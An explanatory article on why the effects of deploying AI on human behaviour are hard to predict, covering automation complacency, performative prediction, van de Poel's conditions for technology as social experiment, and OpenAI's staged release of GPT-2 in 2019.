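# Predicting how AI deployment changes human behaviour, and staging and monitoring its release

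## Why the effects of a new AI system on people are hard to predict

Deployment is the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to the people who will use it. Developers first run pre-release tests, such as benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with known answers), trial use by experts and deliberate attacks on the system's safeguards. These tests measure what the system does, but the outcome of deployment also depends on how people change their behaviour once they have the system. Economists, engineering psychologists and philosophers of technology have studied such responses for decades, in cars, factories and economic forecasts as well as in AI. Their work is relevant to deciding how to release a system when nobody yet knows how it will affect the people around it.

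### A reviewer and a drafting tool

In an invented example, 20% of an office's drafts contain errors, and a human reviewer catches 90% of the faulty drafts, so 2% of all drafts go out wrong. The office then buys an AI tool that cuts the share of faulty drafts to 5%. If the reviewer stays as vigilant as before, only 0.5% of all drafts go out wrong. But the reviewer now sees nineteen clean drafts for every faulty one and may start to skim. If the reviewer catches only half of the faulty drafts, 2.5% of all drafts go out wrong, which is more than before the office bought the tool.

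| Situation | Drafts with an error | Share caught | Errors caught | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| AI, same vigilance | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| AI, break-even | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| AI, half caught | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |

If q is the share of drafts with an error and s is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, then q × (1 − s) of all drafts go out wrong. When q is 0.05, this equals the old error rate of 0.02 if s is 0.6. The tool therefore improves the office's work if the reviewer catches more than 60% of errors, and makes it worse if the reviewer catches less. Testing the AI alone can't show which will happen, because it measures q but not s. Two offices could buy the same tool because of the same benchmark score and get opposite results. Only a tool with an error rate under 2% would be sure to improve the work, since its drafts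 would have fewer errors than the old process even if nobody reviewed them.

This can happen even when the reviewer is not lazy. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search that takes time. If an error is present, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). A reviewer who weighs those minutes against the harm from a missed error keeps checking until the chance that a draft contains an unfound error drops to a fixed threshold. That threshold depends on κ and on the harm from a missed error, not on the quality of the drafts. In the invented office, it is 2%. If the reviewer is correctly told that the tool errs in 5% of drafts, they check less and catch only 60% of errors, so 2% of drafts still go out wrong. The office saves time, but its finished work is no more accurate than before. If the reviewer underestimates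 the tool's error rate by just one percentage point, believing it to be 4%, they catch only 50% of errors, and the share of drafts that go out wrong rises to 2.5%.

This is a model, and Lijo tried it out only on AI reviewers. How people respond is an empirical matter.

### Behavioural adaptation

A behavioural adaptation is a change in what people do because a system is there, such as checking less or taking on different tasks. The longest-running quantitative dispute about it concerns cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the first American car safety regulations, which from 1966 required seat belts and other devices. As Peltzman and Strong recount in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he found that, with other factors held constant, the rules led to more accidents but milder ones, and the number of drivers killed did not change. On this account, protected drivers drove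 less carefully, an idea economists call risk compensation.

Later studies have cast doubt on Peltzman's 1975 finding. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some offsetting behaviour in data over time, but the engineering benefit of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than the federal safety agency had estimated, and found no significant support for the compensation theory. Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but maintains that critics dispute only the size of the response, which somewhat understates the disagreement, given Cohen and Einav's results. Most tests of the theory did find some offsetting, according to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using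 disaggregate data*, but they relied on national or state totals, which don't show how individual drivers behaved. The theory predicts the likely direction of the response but not its size, which determines whether a safety device saves lives.

Automation also makes it hard for people to stay attentive. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators of industrial plants and aircraft whose remaining job was to watch automatic controls and step in when they failed. It cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Operators therefore stop monitoring effectively once the automation has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

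A real experiment found behaviour close to that of the invented reviewer. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and randomly assigned them a perfect AI, a good one, a poorer one or none. The recruiters knew which kind they had. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application, accepted its recommendation more readily and judged less accurately than those with the poorer AI.

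The result does not hold everywhere. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people online sorted true statements from false ones with the help of an AI's probability estimates. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but the loss was too small to cancel the benefit of the AI's information. They also gave the AI too little weight, and would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it when it was confident. Benchmarks of the two AIs would not have shown that the recruiters would rely too much on a good AI while these participants would rely on one too little.

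The effects also depend on how easy the AI's errors are to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and changes code by itself. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, although the instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants resolved 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. If the AI's errors are more plausible than a colleague's, the reviewer in the office could therefore fall below the break-even rate even without skimming, and would probably not notice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that, on difficult questions, showing people the AI's two top answers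 raised their accuracy well above the unaided level when the AI was right, but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong.

### Unplanned uses and different users

Testers can only try the uses they think of. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen (2025) observes that benchmarks for large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) tend to target known capabilities and may overlook unknown ones, and that a test can hardly reproduce the setting in which an organisation will use a model. Mollen's examples of these settings include New York schools that tried language models for lesson planning and a US Department of Defense trial that included planning for possible global conflicts. A model's score for accuracy or politeness in one of these settings does not carry over to the other.

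In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks on that basis. Google's computerised glasses fit this definition, unlike a bridge of a known design. He argues that such technologies are likely to have unanticipated social consequences even after every reasonable effort to anticipate them.

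The effects also depend on the user, but skill and experience do not consistently lead to better results. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, the experienced ones accounted for the harmful effect: they improved on the poorer AI's advice, but with the better AI they did worse than their inexperienced colleagues. An average over one group of users is therefore a weak guide to another group. It is even weaker if the pilot users volunteered, because volunteers may be keener or more skilled than later users (a selection effect).

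### Effects of scale and time

Some effects of an AI system appear only when many people use it. A route planner can save one driver time by sending them down an empty side street, but if it sends everyone there, the street fills up. Mollen makes the same point about job automation, which nobody can measure by examining the model.

Other effects take time to appear. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one in which the agent had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that alarm fades quickly, and that a short test full of obvious failures will overstate how carefully people check in ordinary use.

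Skills fade more slowly. Bainbridge argued that an operator who only watches gradually becomes inexperienced again, and has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. The full effect can also take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, and the plant was "riding on their skills", which their successors would never acquire. A trial with today's experts can look reassuring simply because they learned to do the work without AI. There is now some evidence of deskilling, a loss of unaided ability after a period of working with AI, among doctors who perform colonoscopies. The length of observation needed depends on the effect. Van de Poel notes that engineers have learned a good deal about running reactors from fifty years of nuclear power, but very little about storing waste for 10,000 years.

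### Systems that change the data used to judge them

Suppose the manager of the invented office judges the AI tool by the number of errors the reviewer reports. The reviewer reports 45 errors a month while vigilant, but only 25 after becoming less careful. The tool seems to have improved by nearly half, although it has not changed and more faulty drafts are going out.

Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues gave a mathematical form to a related problem in 2020, under the name performative prediction. Machine learning normally assumes a fixed source of data. A developer looks for the model settings θ (theta) that make the average error as small as possible on data from a distribution D, which describes how often each kind of case occurs. The assumption fails when the model influences the cases. The distribution then depends on which model is in use, so D becomes D(θ), and the quantity to minimise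 is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ).

Here z is a single case, such as a patient's record and what later happened to the patient. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with settings θ does on that case, E is the average over all cases, and PR is the performative risk. θ appears twice because changing the settings changes both the model's answers and the distribution of cases it faces. Data from before the release come from the old distribution, so a low error on them does not show that the performative risk is low.

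*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that a hospital warning system predicts a risk so that staff will act to prevent it, which makes the prediction wrong. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of collapse, the staff treat them, and 10 collapse instead of 40. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk. If engineers retrain it on these records without correcting for the treatment, it will learn that such patients have a 10% risk. It will then raise no alarm for the next 100 similar patients, the staff won't treat them, and 40 will collapse.

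In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a forecast published with authority would change the economy it described and so could not in general be accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how three later scholars showed that this was too pessimistic, because if outcomes respond continuously to the forecast, some forecast will come true even after it is published. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learning algorithm can always find accurate predictions efficiently, even where people's reactions change abruptly.

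Two features of that proof matter for AI releases. First, the algorithm does not know in advance how people will react, so it has to put predictions into use and observe the results. Second, accuracy is a poor goal. If a bank fails with exactly the probability that a trusted agency announces, every announcement is accurate, including 0%, which ensures that the bank survives, and 100%, which ensures that it fails. An accurate forecast may therefore have helped to cause a bad result. Perdomo shows that a predictor can pass every test of calibration (agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) and still have the highest possible performative risk.

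### The control dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described the problem this creates for anyone who wants to steer a technology, known as the control dilemma. Early on, people can easily change the technology, but they don't know its social effects and so don't know what to change. By the time they can see the effects, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge put it in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and Educational Technology* (Croy, 1996).

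Late intervention is difficult because of lock-in, the state in which people or institutions depend on a technology so much that it is hard to withdraw, even though the code may be simple to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that an effective intervention also requires administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. It describes the conditions for knowledge and for control as "often in tension", which is more careful than the usual slogan and allows for cases in which a harm shows early or a late change is still easy.

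An obvious remedy is to forecast better, and van de Poel describes several decades of attempts to do that. These attempts are worthwhile, but they address only ignorance and do not make unforeseen problems easier to correct late. They can also misdirect attention. Van de Poel's example is the "grey goo" scenario, in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet. It drew attention away from likelier problems with nanotechnology. Mollen records disagreement about whether the limits of forecasting are a defect of present methods or lie in the nature of social change.

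The best evidence that these effects can be predicted comes from Agarwal and colleagues. They measured how accurately people classified statements at each level of AI confidence, used the measurements to predict the results of five ways of dividing the work between people and AI, and then tested all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result. But the predictions relied on an experiment with people who already had the AI in front of them, and they covered one short task. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a failed attempt by the US Air Force Academy to group its students to maximise their performance. The plan failed because its designers had not allowed for students choosing whom to associate with inside the groups. Forecasts of behaviour can therefore be good when they draw on observations of people in nearly the same situation, but for a new kind of system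 those observations begin with its release.

### Ways of learning from a release

Van de Poel's alternative, drawn from Karl Popper, Charles Lindblom and Collingridge, is to introduce a technology gradually, watch for its social effects, and use the findings to correct both the technology and the way it is introduced. Van de Poel sets ethical conditions on this approach because the people affected become subjects of an experiment.

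A staged rollout gives a system more users or more freedom in steps, with a decision between steps. Monitoring means collecting evidence on the system and its users after release to decide whether to continue, change or stop. That evidence is hard to interpret without a comparison group of people, tasks or sites that don't have the system, which shows what would have happened anyway. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the system, which keeps keen or skilled users from clustering in one group. An A/B test is a randomised trial inside a product, where some users get a new version and others keep the old one.

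The invented office could run such a trial, but it would face some typical difficulties. It should assign the tool by reviewer rather than by draft, because a reviewer who relaxes over AI drafts may also relax over the others, which would spoil the comparison. Reviewers' own reports will not include the errors they missed, so somebody else should audit the finished drafts from both groups, as Lijo recommends, without knowing which group each draft came from.

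A pilot may also find no harm simply because it is too small to detect it. Suppose the audit finds 25 faulty drafts among 1,000 with the tool and 20 among 1,000 without it. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +1.8. A confidence interval is a range that expresses the uncertainty due to chance; if the office repeated the trial many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval is compatible with the tool either reducing or increasing faulty drafts. With 20,000 drafts on each side and the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 0.2 and 0.8, and the harm would be clear. The real intervals would be wider, because drafts by the same reviewer resemble one another.

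Even a large trial measures only the average effect of a tool. Lijo shows that if each task is done once, with the tool or without it, the data give only loose limits on the share of tasks in which the tool helped. An A/B test with 1% of drivers also can't reveal what happens when every driver follows the same route planner.

Stopping a release is useful only if it restores something. Reversibility is the extent to which people can undo a release and its effects, and how much money and effort that takes. Switching off the software is often easier than undoing its effects. Suppose that after two years with the tool, the reviewer's unaided catch rate has slipped from 90% to 75%. If the office now withdraws the tool, the old error rate of 20% returns and 5% of the drafts go out wrong, compared with 2.5% with the tool and 2% before it was introduced. It therefore makes sense for the office to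 keep the tool, even though the tool made its work worse. To be able to go back, the office would have had to keep its reviewers in practice from the start, much as Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift.

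## Treating the introduction of a technology as a social experiment

If the invented office gives its drafting tool to every reviewer at once, with no comparison group and no audit, it is still experimenting on its reviewers and on the clients who receive the drafts, but with no plan to learn from the result. Van de Poel starts from the observation that introducing an experimental technology is already an experiment on society, because the technology is likely to bring surprises. Whoever introduces it can only choose whether to run that experiment deliberately and responsibly.

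Meyer (2015) argues that when a company changes its product, running an A/B test without users' consent is sometimes more ethical than following a hunch and imposing one version on everyone. People tend to distrust experiments but not untested innovations, a habit she calls the "A/B illusion". Her argument applies only where the change would otherwise have reached everyone, so it is no reason to try out a product that its maker could have held back.

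### Where the idea comes from

In 1945 the philosopher Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers try changes in a limited part of society and learn from their errors. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom also defended small steps, but on the grounds that planners cannot process enough information to work out the best policy in advance and so have to "muddle through" by trial and error. Collingridge and others later applied this thinking to technology.

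Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger introduced the idea of experiments to engineering ethics in a 1983 textbook that described engineering as a form of social experimentation. They proposed informed consent as the main test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. In 1994 Krohn and Weyer used the term "real-world experiments", mainly because the risks of new technologies were hard to predict.

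### From medical codes to sixteen conditions

Popper and Lindblom explained why small steps help people learn, but an experimenter also has duties to the people in the experiment. Van de Poel drew these duties from medicine and from four principles that the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress set out: avoiding harm (non-maleficence), doing good (beneficence), respect for autonomy, and justice.

He then read three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code (written in response to Nazi experiments), the Declaration of Helsinki, and the part of the US "Common Rule" that lists the criteria for approving a study. He labelled each article with the principles behind it, grouped the articles that impose similar duties, and asked whether each duty still made sense outside a clinic. The four principles covered everything except two passages that specify who must carry out a duty. He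 labelled those passages "responsibility".

Some duties from the medical codes, such as monitoring, carried over almost unchanged, while others had to be replaced. The codes require a favourable balance of benefits and risks, but nobody can calculate that balance for a technology whose effects are unknown. Van de Poel therefore asks only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit. A clinical trial has a qualified investigator in charge, whereas engineers, companies, governments and users are all involved in introducing a new technology, so he asks for a clear division of responsibilities among them.

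| Principle | Condition |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way of learning about risks and benefits remains |
| | 2. Monitoring of data and risks, with attention to privacy |
| | 3. Ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment |
| | 4. Containment of risks as far as is reasonable |
| | 5. Deliberate scaling up, to prevent large-scale harm and learn more |
| | 6. A flexible set-up that avoids lock-in |
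| | 7. No damage to resilience (the ability to cope with surprises) |
| Doing good | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefits |
| | 9. Clear responsibilities for every part of the experiment, from set-up to stopping |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Subjects receive information |
| | 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment |
| | 12. Subjects can influence how it starts, runs and ends |
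| | 13. Subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit in particular |
| | 15. A fair distribution of hazards and benefits |
| | 16. Reversal of harm or, where that is impossible, compensation |

Van de Poel treats these conditions as prima facie duties, which bind people unless a weightier moral reason overrides them. He expects the conditions to change with experience and warns against using the table as a checklist. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, accepts the warning but asks which conditions, if any, are essential. This matters because the conditions can conflict. For example, if the drafting tool turns out to be good, a slow rollout delays its benefits for most clients.

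### What the main conditions require

**Other means of learning.** Condition 1 requires developers to use reasonable laboratory and field tests before they experiment on society at large. The office could run the tool on old drafts, plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. This would be cheap and safe, though the reviewer would probably be more vigilant in a short test than in everyday work. The word "reasonable" therefore matters, because no experimental technology could meet a condition that required certainty.

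**Monitoring.** Some important effects will be ones the developer did not plan to measure. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to warehouses and cites Amazon, which introduced robots to make jobs better and safer. Between 2016 and 2019, the rate of serious injuries was 50% higher in its warehouses with robots than in those without. This doesn't prove that the robots caused the extra injuries, since Amazon may have put them in its busiest warehouses. But a company that monitored only picking speed would not have known to investigate.

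Monitoring also reduces privacy. Recording how many seconds a reviewer spends on each draft would show whether they are skimming, but it is a form of workplace surveillance.

**Willingness to stop.** Condition 3 covers both the ability and the will to stop. The people who decide have often invested money or reputation in the technology, so it helps to settle beforehand what finding would end the trial and who will make the decision. The wording of the stopping rule can determine whether the trial continues. The office's small audit was compatible with either a fall or a rise in faulty drafts. Given that result, the office would continue under a rule to continue unless the audit proves harm, but would stop under a rule to continue only once the audit has ruled out any increase.

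Van de Poel also wants organisations to adapt a technology when they find problems, but Mollen doubts that early detection will lead to better language models. Engineers can't redesign a language model after a single bad outcome as they might redesign a toaster, and an organisation that only pays for access can only change how it uses the model or stop using it. The objection is weaker for developers, who can retrain a model or bring back an earlier version.

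**Scaling up.** Small steps limit the number of people a surprise can hurt, and a simple calculation shows how much the size of the step matters. Suppose a stage of n uses passes without a serious harm. The true rate of harm is then, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one case. If the next stage is k times as large, it contains kn uses, and the expected number of serious harms is at most about

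kn × 3/n = 3k.

Going from 300 uses to 3,000 therefore risks up to about 30 serious harms, while going straight from 300 to 300,000 risks up to about 3,000. The calculation assumes that somebody would notice a harm, that later users resemble earlier ones, and that the rate of harm stays the same as use grows and time passes. Behavioural adaptation can break these assumptions, so the next stage still needs monitoring even if no harm was observed in the first.

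**Avoiding lock-in.** Condition 6 also covers cases where people stop considering other technologies. To stay free to switch, the office could sign a short contract as well as keeping its reviewers in practice. But people who know that a tool may disappear next month will probably not reorganise their work around it, so the trials that are easiest to reverse may provide the least evidence about long-term dependence. The framework does not resolve this difficulty.

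**Reversal or compensation.** The lecture slides *Experimenting with Nuclear Waste* list four ways of dealing with bad consequences: remediation, reconstruction, containment and compensation. They advise planning for compensation early, since some consequences will be irreversible. In the office, retraining a reviewer whose skills have slipped would be remediation, recalling faulty drafts before clients act on them would be containment, and paying clients for their losses would be compensation. To be able to compensate clients, the office would need to set money aside and record which client received which draft. In more open settings such a record may not exist, and Mollen points out that researchers can't compensate the people they have harmed unless they can identify them.

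### Why individual consent fails

Martin and Schinzinger's rule of informed consent works best when each person bears their own risk. A patient can refuse a trial drug, but a chemical plant explosion harms the neighbours who objected along with those who agreed. Requiring everyone's consent would give each affected person a veto, however large the benefit to society, and often nobody could list everyone affected. The consent would also be poorly informed, because some of the possible effects of an experimental technology are unknown, whereas doctors running a drug trial usually know the possible effects even if they are unsure of the probabilities.

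Martin and Schinzinger saw part of the problem and proposed consent by proxy. The developer would publicise the information that a rational person would need, and a group with similar interests and exposure to the risk would consent on behalf of everyone else. Van de Poel replies that if the group must be unanimous, any one member can again veto the technology. If a majority is enough, the procedure may well be legitimate, but it is doubtful whether it still counts as informed consent. In either case, the developer can't publicise information that nobody has.

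He replaces individual consent with conditions 10 to 13. These require that subjects receive the available information, that a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment, and that subjects have a say in how it runs and can leave. Because a majority could approve an experiment that sacrifices a minority, the conditions on vulnerable people, fair distribution and compensation limit what an approved experiment may impose.

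The right to withdraw is the closest of these to individual consent, and it is weakest where people depend most on the institution running the experiment. Mollen asks how anyone can meaningfully opt out of an AI system at their workplace or in a government office. Hosseini and colleagues add that power imbalances at work can lead employees to do things they would rather not do. A reviewer whose manager has just bought the drafting tool may have a formal right to refuse it but be unable to do so in practice.

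### Gradual testing in education

*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, including van de Poel, 2025) turns the sixteen conditions into four procedures for schools and universities. The conditions themselves do not specify which documents an ethics committee should ask for or when it should refuse.

Researchers test the tool gradually, first in small trials of a prototype in a controlled setting, then in a field experiment, and finally in a field experiment with a representative sample. They also check for risks and side effects, such as students becoming dependent on the tool. Under the heading "explainability and severity", researchers must register in advance how they expect the tool to work, who is responsible for what, and when they will stop. Good earlier results are not enough to justify a trial,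 because they may reflect correlation rather than cause. Under democratic oversight, students and teachers sit on an advisory council, and riskier cases go to a public committee.

The procedures' requirements depend on how much the AI does by itself, rated on a six-level scale adapted from the car industry. At level 2, the AI offers supporting information while the teacher keeps full control. From level 4, the teacher sometimes hands over oversight, and at level 6 the AI controls every task.

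| Level of automation | Three-stage testing | Reports of problems | Public committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Recommended | Users can report problems in the application | Not needed |
| 3 | Recommended | Users can report problems in the application | Local bodies may refer the case |
| 4 and 5 | Required | Researchers also ask users, with extra consent | Local bodies may refer the case |
| 6 | Required | Researchers also ask users, with extra consent | Local bodies must refer the case |

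Existing ethics committees could adopt most of this now, but somebody would have to set up the public committee. Its model is the American biosafety system, in which local committees can refer high-risk proposals to a national body that holds public hearings.

These procedures fill a gap in the original framework. Van de Poel's conditions are designed for learning by trial and error and do not explicitly require a comparison group, so the office could meet all sixteen and still not know whether its tool had made things worse. Dekker and colleagues insist on experiments that can establish cause. However, they have not tested the procedures, and they acknowledge that yet another requirement may put researchers off. They also concede that a trial of one use can miss others, such as students using a feedback tool to cheat, and that trials may come only after a product is on the market.

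The scale of automation records who is formally in control. This is a reasonable guide to legal responsibility but a poor guide to behavioural adaptation, such as changes in how closely people check the AI's output. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment made every decision themselves, yet judged less accurately with the better AI than with the worse one. A comparable tool for teachers would sit near the bottom of the scale and so receive the lightest scrutiny.

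### Whether "experiment" is the right word

Peterson (2017), in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, criticises three possible motivations for the idea, continuing a dispute that began in 2013. Van de Poel's reply that year, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments*, summarises the objection that his proposal replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with a new one. *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press' summary of a chapter in Peterson's textbook, words the new question as whether the technology is "an ethically acceptable social experiment". If people must weigh the same harms and benefits to answer both questions, the label "social experiment" is irrelevant.

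The 2015 framework suggests that the two questions call for different evidence. The office needs to know the drafting tool's effects to judge whether the tool is acceptable, but it can judge a trial of the tool by checking today whether an auditor is in place, who has the power to stop the trial and how many clients are exposed. One trial of the tool can therefore be acceptable when another isn't. Peterson's objection still has some force, because these safeguards don't depend on calling the trial an "experiment". Anyone who exposes others to unknown risks arguably has a duty to watch for harm. The word mainly brings in medical ethics as a model, and the same summary notes that no institution has yet formally tested the approach.

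Other critics cited by Mollen say that the concept is now applied so broadly that it has no analytical value. In a laboratory, the experimenter stands outside the system, controls the conditions and keeps the treatment fixed. When a society adopts a technology, companies, regulators and users are all part of the system and act for their own reasons. If the developer also keeps changing the product, it becomes unclear which version produced the result. These differences also weaken the case for borrowing rules from medicine.

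Van de Poel accepts much of this description. He writes that such experiments have no clearly distinguishable experimenter, so he requires a clear division of responsibilities. He also points out that stricter social experiments are possible. Between 1968 and 1982, researchers in the United States tested income support schemes, using random assignment and control groups as far as they could. A release can therefore be more or less like a real experiment. The critics are right that calling a launch an experiment doesn't make it informative, and the word could make a company look scientific when it has no plan to learn anything.

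### Who bears the risks and who keeps the knowledge

Mollen sets this dispute aside and studies the narrower activity of organisations putting language models into live use to learn from them. This avoids stretching the concept of an experiment, since these organisations are doing research, though often without control groups.

The risks of such research may fall on the people with the least protection. Mollen expects a tendency to run tests where regulation is weak or where people know little about the dangers. Linnet Taylor's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives examples, including trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps. Researchers working in an open setting may also not know who their subjects are, so they may be unable to give vulnerable people the extra protection that condition 14 requires.

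Companies gain most of the knowledge from these experiments. They choose what to study, and may prefer questions about short-term revenue to those about social harms. They also have commercial reasons to keep the data private, which prevents outsiders from checking the results. Even when a public body runs its own trial, the supplier may benefit most, particularly if the body builds the product into its operations and cannot easily switch to another.

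Ethics review does little to correct this, because it generally binds scientific researchers and often does not apply to companies. In a joint project, the company can collect data that its university partner could not collect without consent. Mollen considers two compatible remedies. Compulsory review would give companies a concrete reason to comply and governments a point to intervene, but it can become a formality. Ethics training and voluntary advice may make researchers want to do good, but people have little protection when a company ignores what is taught or advised.

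Van de Poel's framework is less helpful on who owns the knowledge an experiment produces than on the experiment's risks. The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to register their studies in a public database and to publish the results. In his comparison of the codes, van de Poel notes that neither duty has a counterpart among his sixteen conditions. Under these conditions, a company could therefore monitor its users, scale up carefully, stop when it finds harm and compensate the people affected without telling other developers what went wrong.

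## GPT-2 and the practice of releasing models in stages

In 2019, the American AI company OpenAI released a language model called GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, an early attempt at the gradual scaling up that van de Poel asks for. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening, it could continue coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes. Anyone with the file of weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

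### The decision to hold the model back

In February 2019 OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 about 8% of the full size and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, online impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). The company added that there could be others it had not anticipated.

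OpenAI's benchmarks for GPT-2 measured how well the model predicted text and answered questions. OpenAI could not tell from them whether anyone would use the model for propaganda or whether readers would believe the result, because that depended on people. The company called its release decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was right. Other researchers could build a similar model, so OpenAI hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for a debate about what AI researchers should publish.

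In its February announcement, OpenAI promised further discussion after six months but did not promise further releases. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its position in May and adopted what it called a "staged release", a plan to publish larger and larger versions of the model.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A list of possible misuses |
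| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model of this size |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Readers found selected samples almost as credible as real news |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Little further gain in credibility, and no strong evidence of misuse |

### Research between the steps

From May, OpenAI shared the two largest versions with selected partners to collect evidence before releasing them to the public. OpenAI reported that by August four institutions were studying the model. Cornell University examined how easily it could mislead readers, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use it, and the University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after the model was fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a particular kind of text.

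The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen which samples to show, as a propagandist would, so the result applies to a model working with a human editor and probably overstates how convincing fully automated spam would be. When OpenAI announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version, it wrote that such findings made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

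In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of the models' text on a ten-point scale. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small, 0.19-point increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

Looking only at the increase makes some sense. OpenAI could not take back the smaller version it had already released, so it could prevent only the harm that the full model would add. But a developer who reasons this way can approve a series of small steps that add up to a change it would have rejected at the start. If it accepts any increase below half a point, for instance, five steps of 0.4 will take the score from 5 to 7. OpenAI's announcements also named no score that would have stopped the next release. In August the company wrote only that a partner's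 findings or malicious use of the latest version could change its plans.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and got it to produce propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could use the model this way but left open whether any would.

Software that recognises machine-written text might have limited the damage, but it was not accurate enough. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 9,500 posts by GPT-2, but also 49,500 by people, so 84% of the flagged posts will be by people. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, the detector would flag 9,990 posts by GPT-2 and only 990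 by people.

By November OpenAI had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no misuse. It could have missed some, because people ran the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI could not observe them, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The 3/n rule for the rate of harm cannot be applied here, because nobody knew how many times people had used the model or could be sure of noticing the harmful uses.

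The delay also gave less protection as the months passed. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI completed its plan anyway, to give others an example of a full staged release. The plan had some influence, as the AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back their largest models.

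### The critics of the GPT-2 release

Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that many academic researchers in 2019 thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had withheld the model from researchers while letting selected news outlets try a demonstration. One AI publication wrote an open letter asking for the full release.

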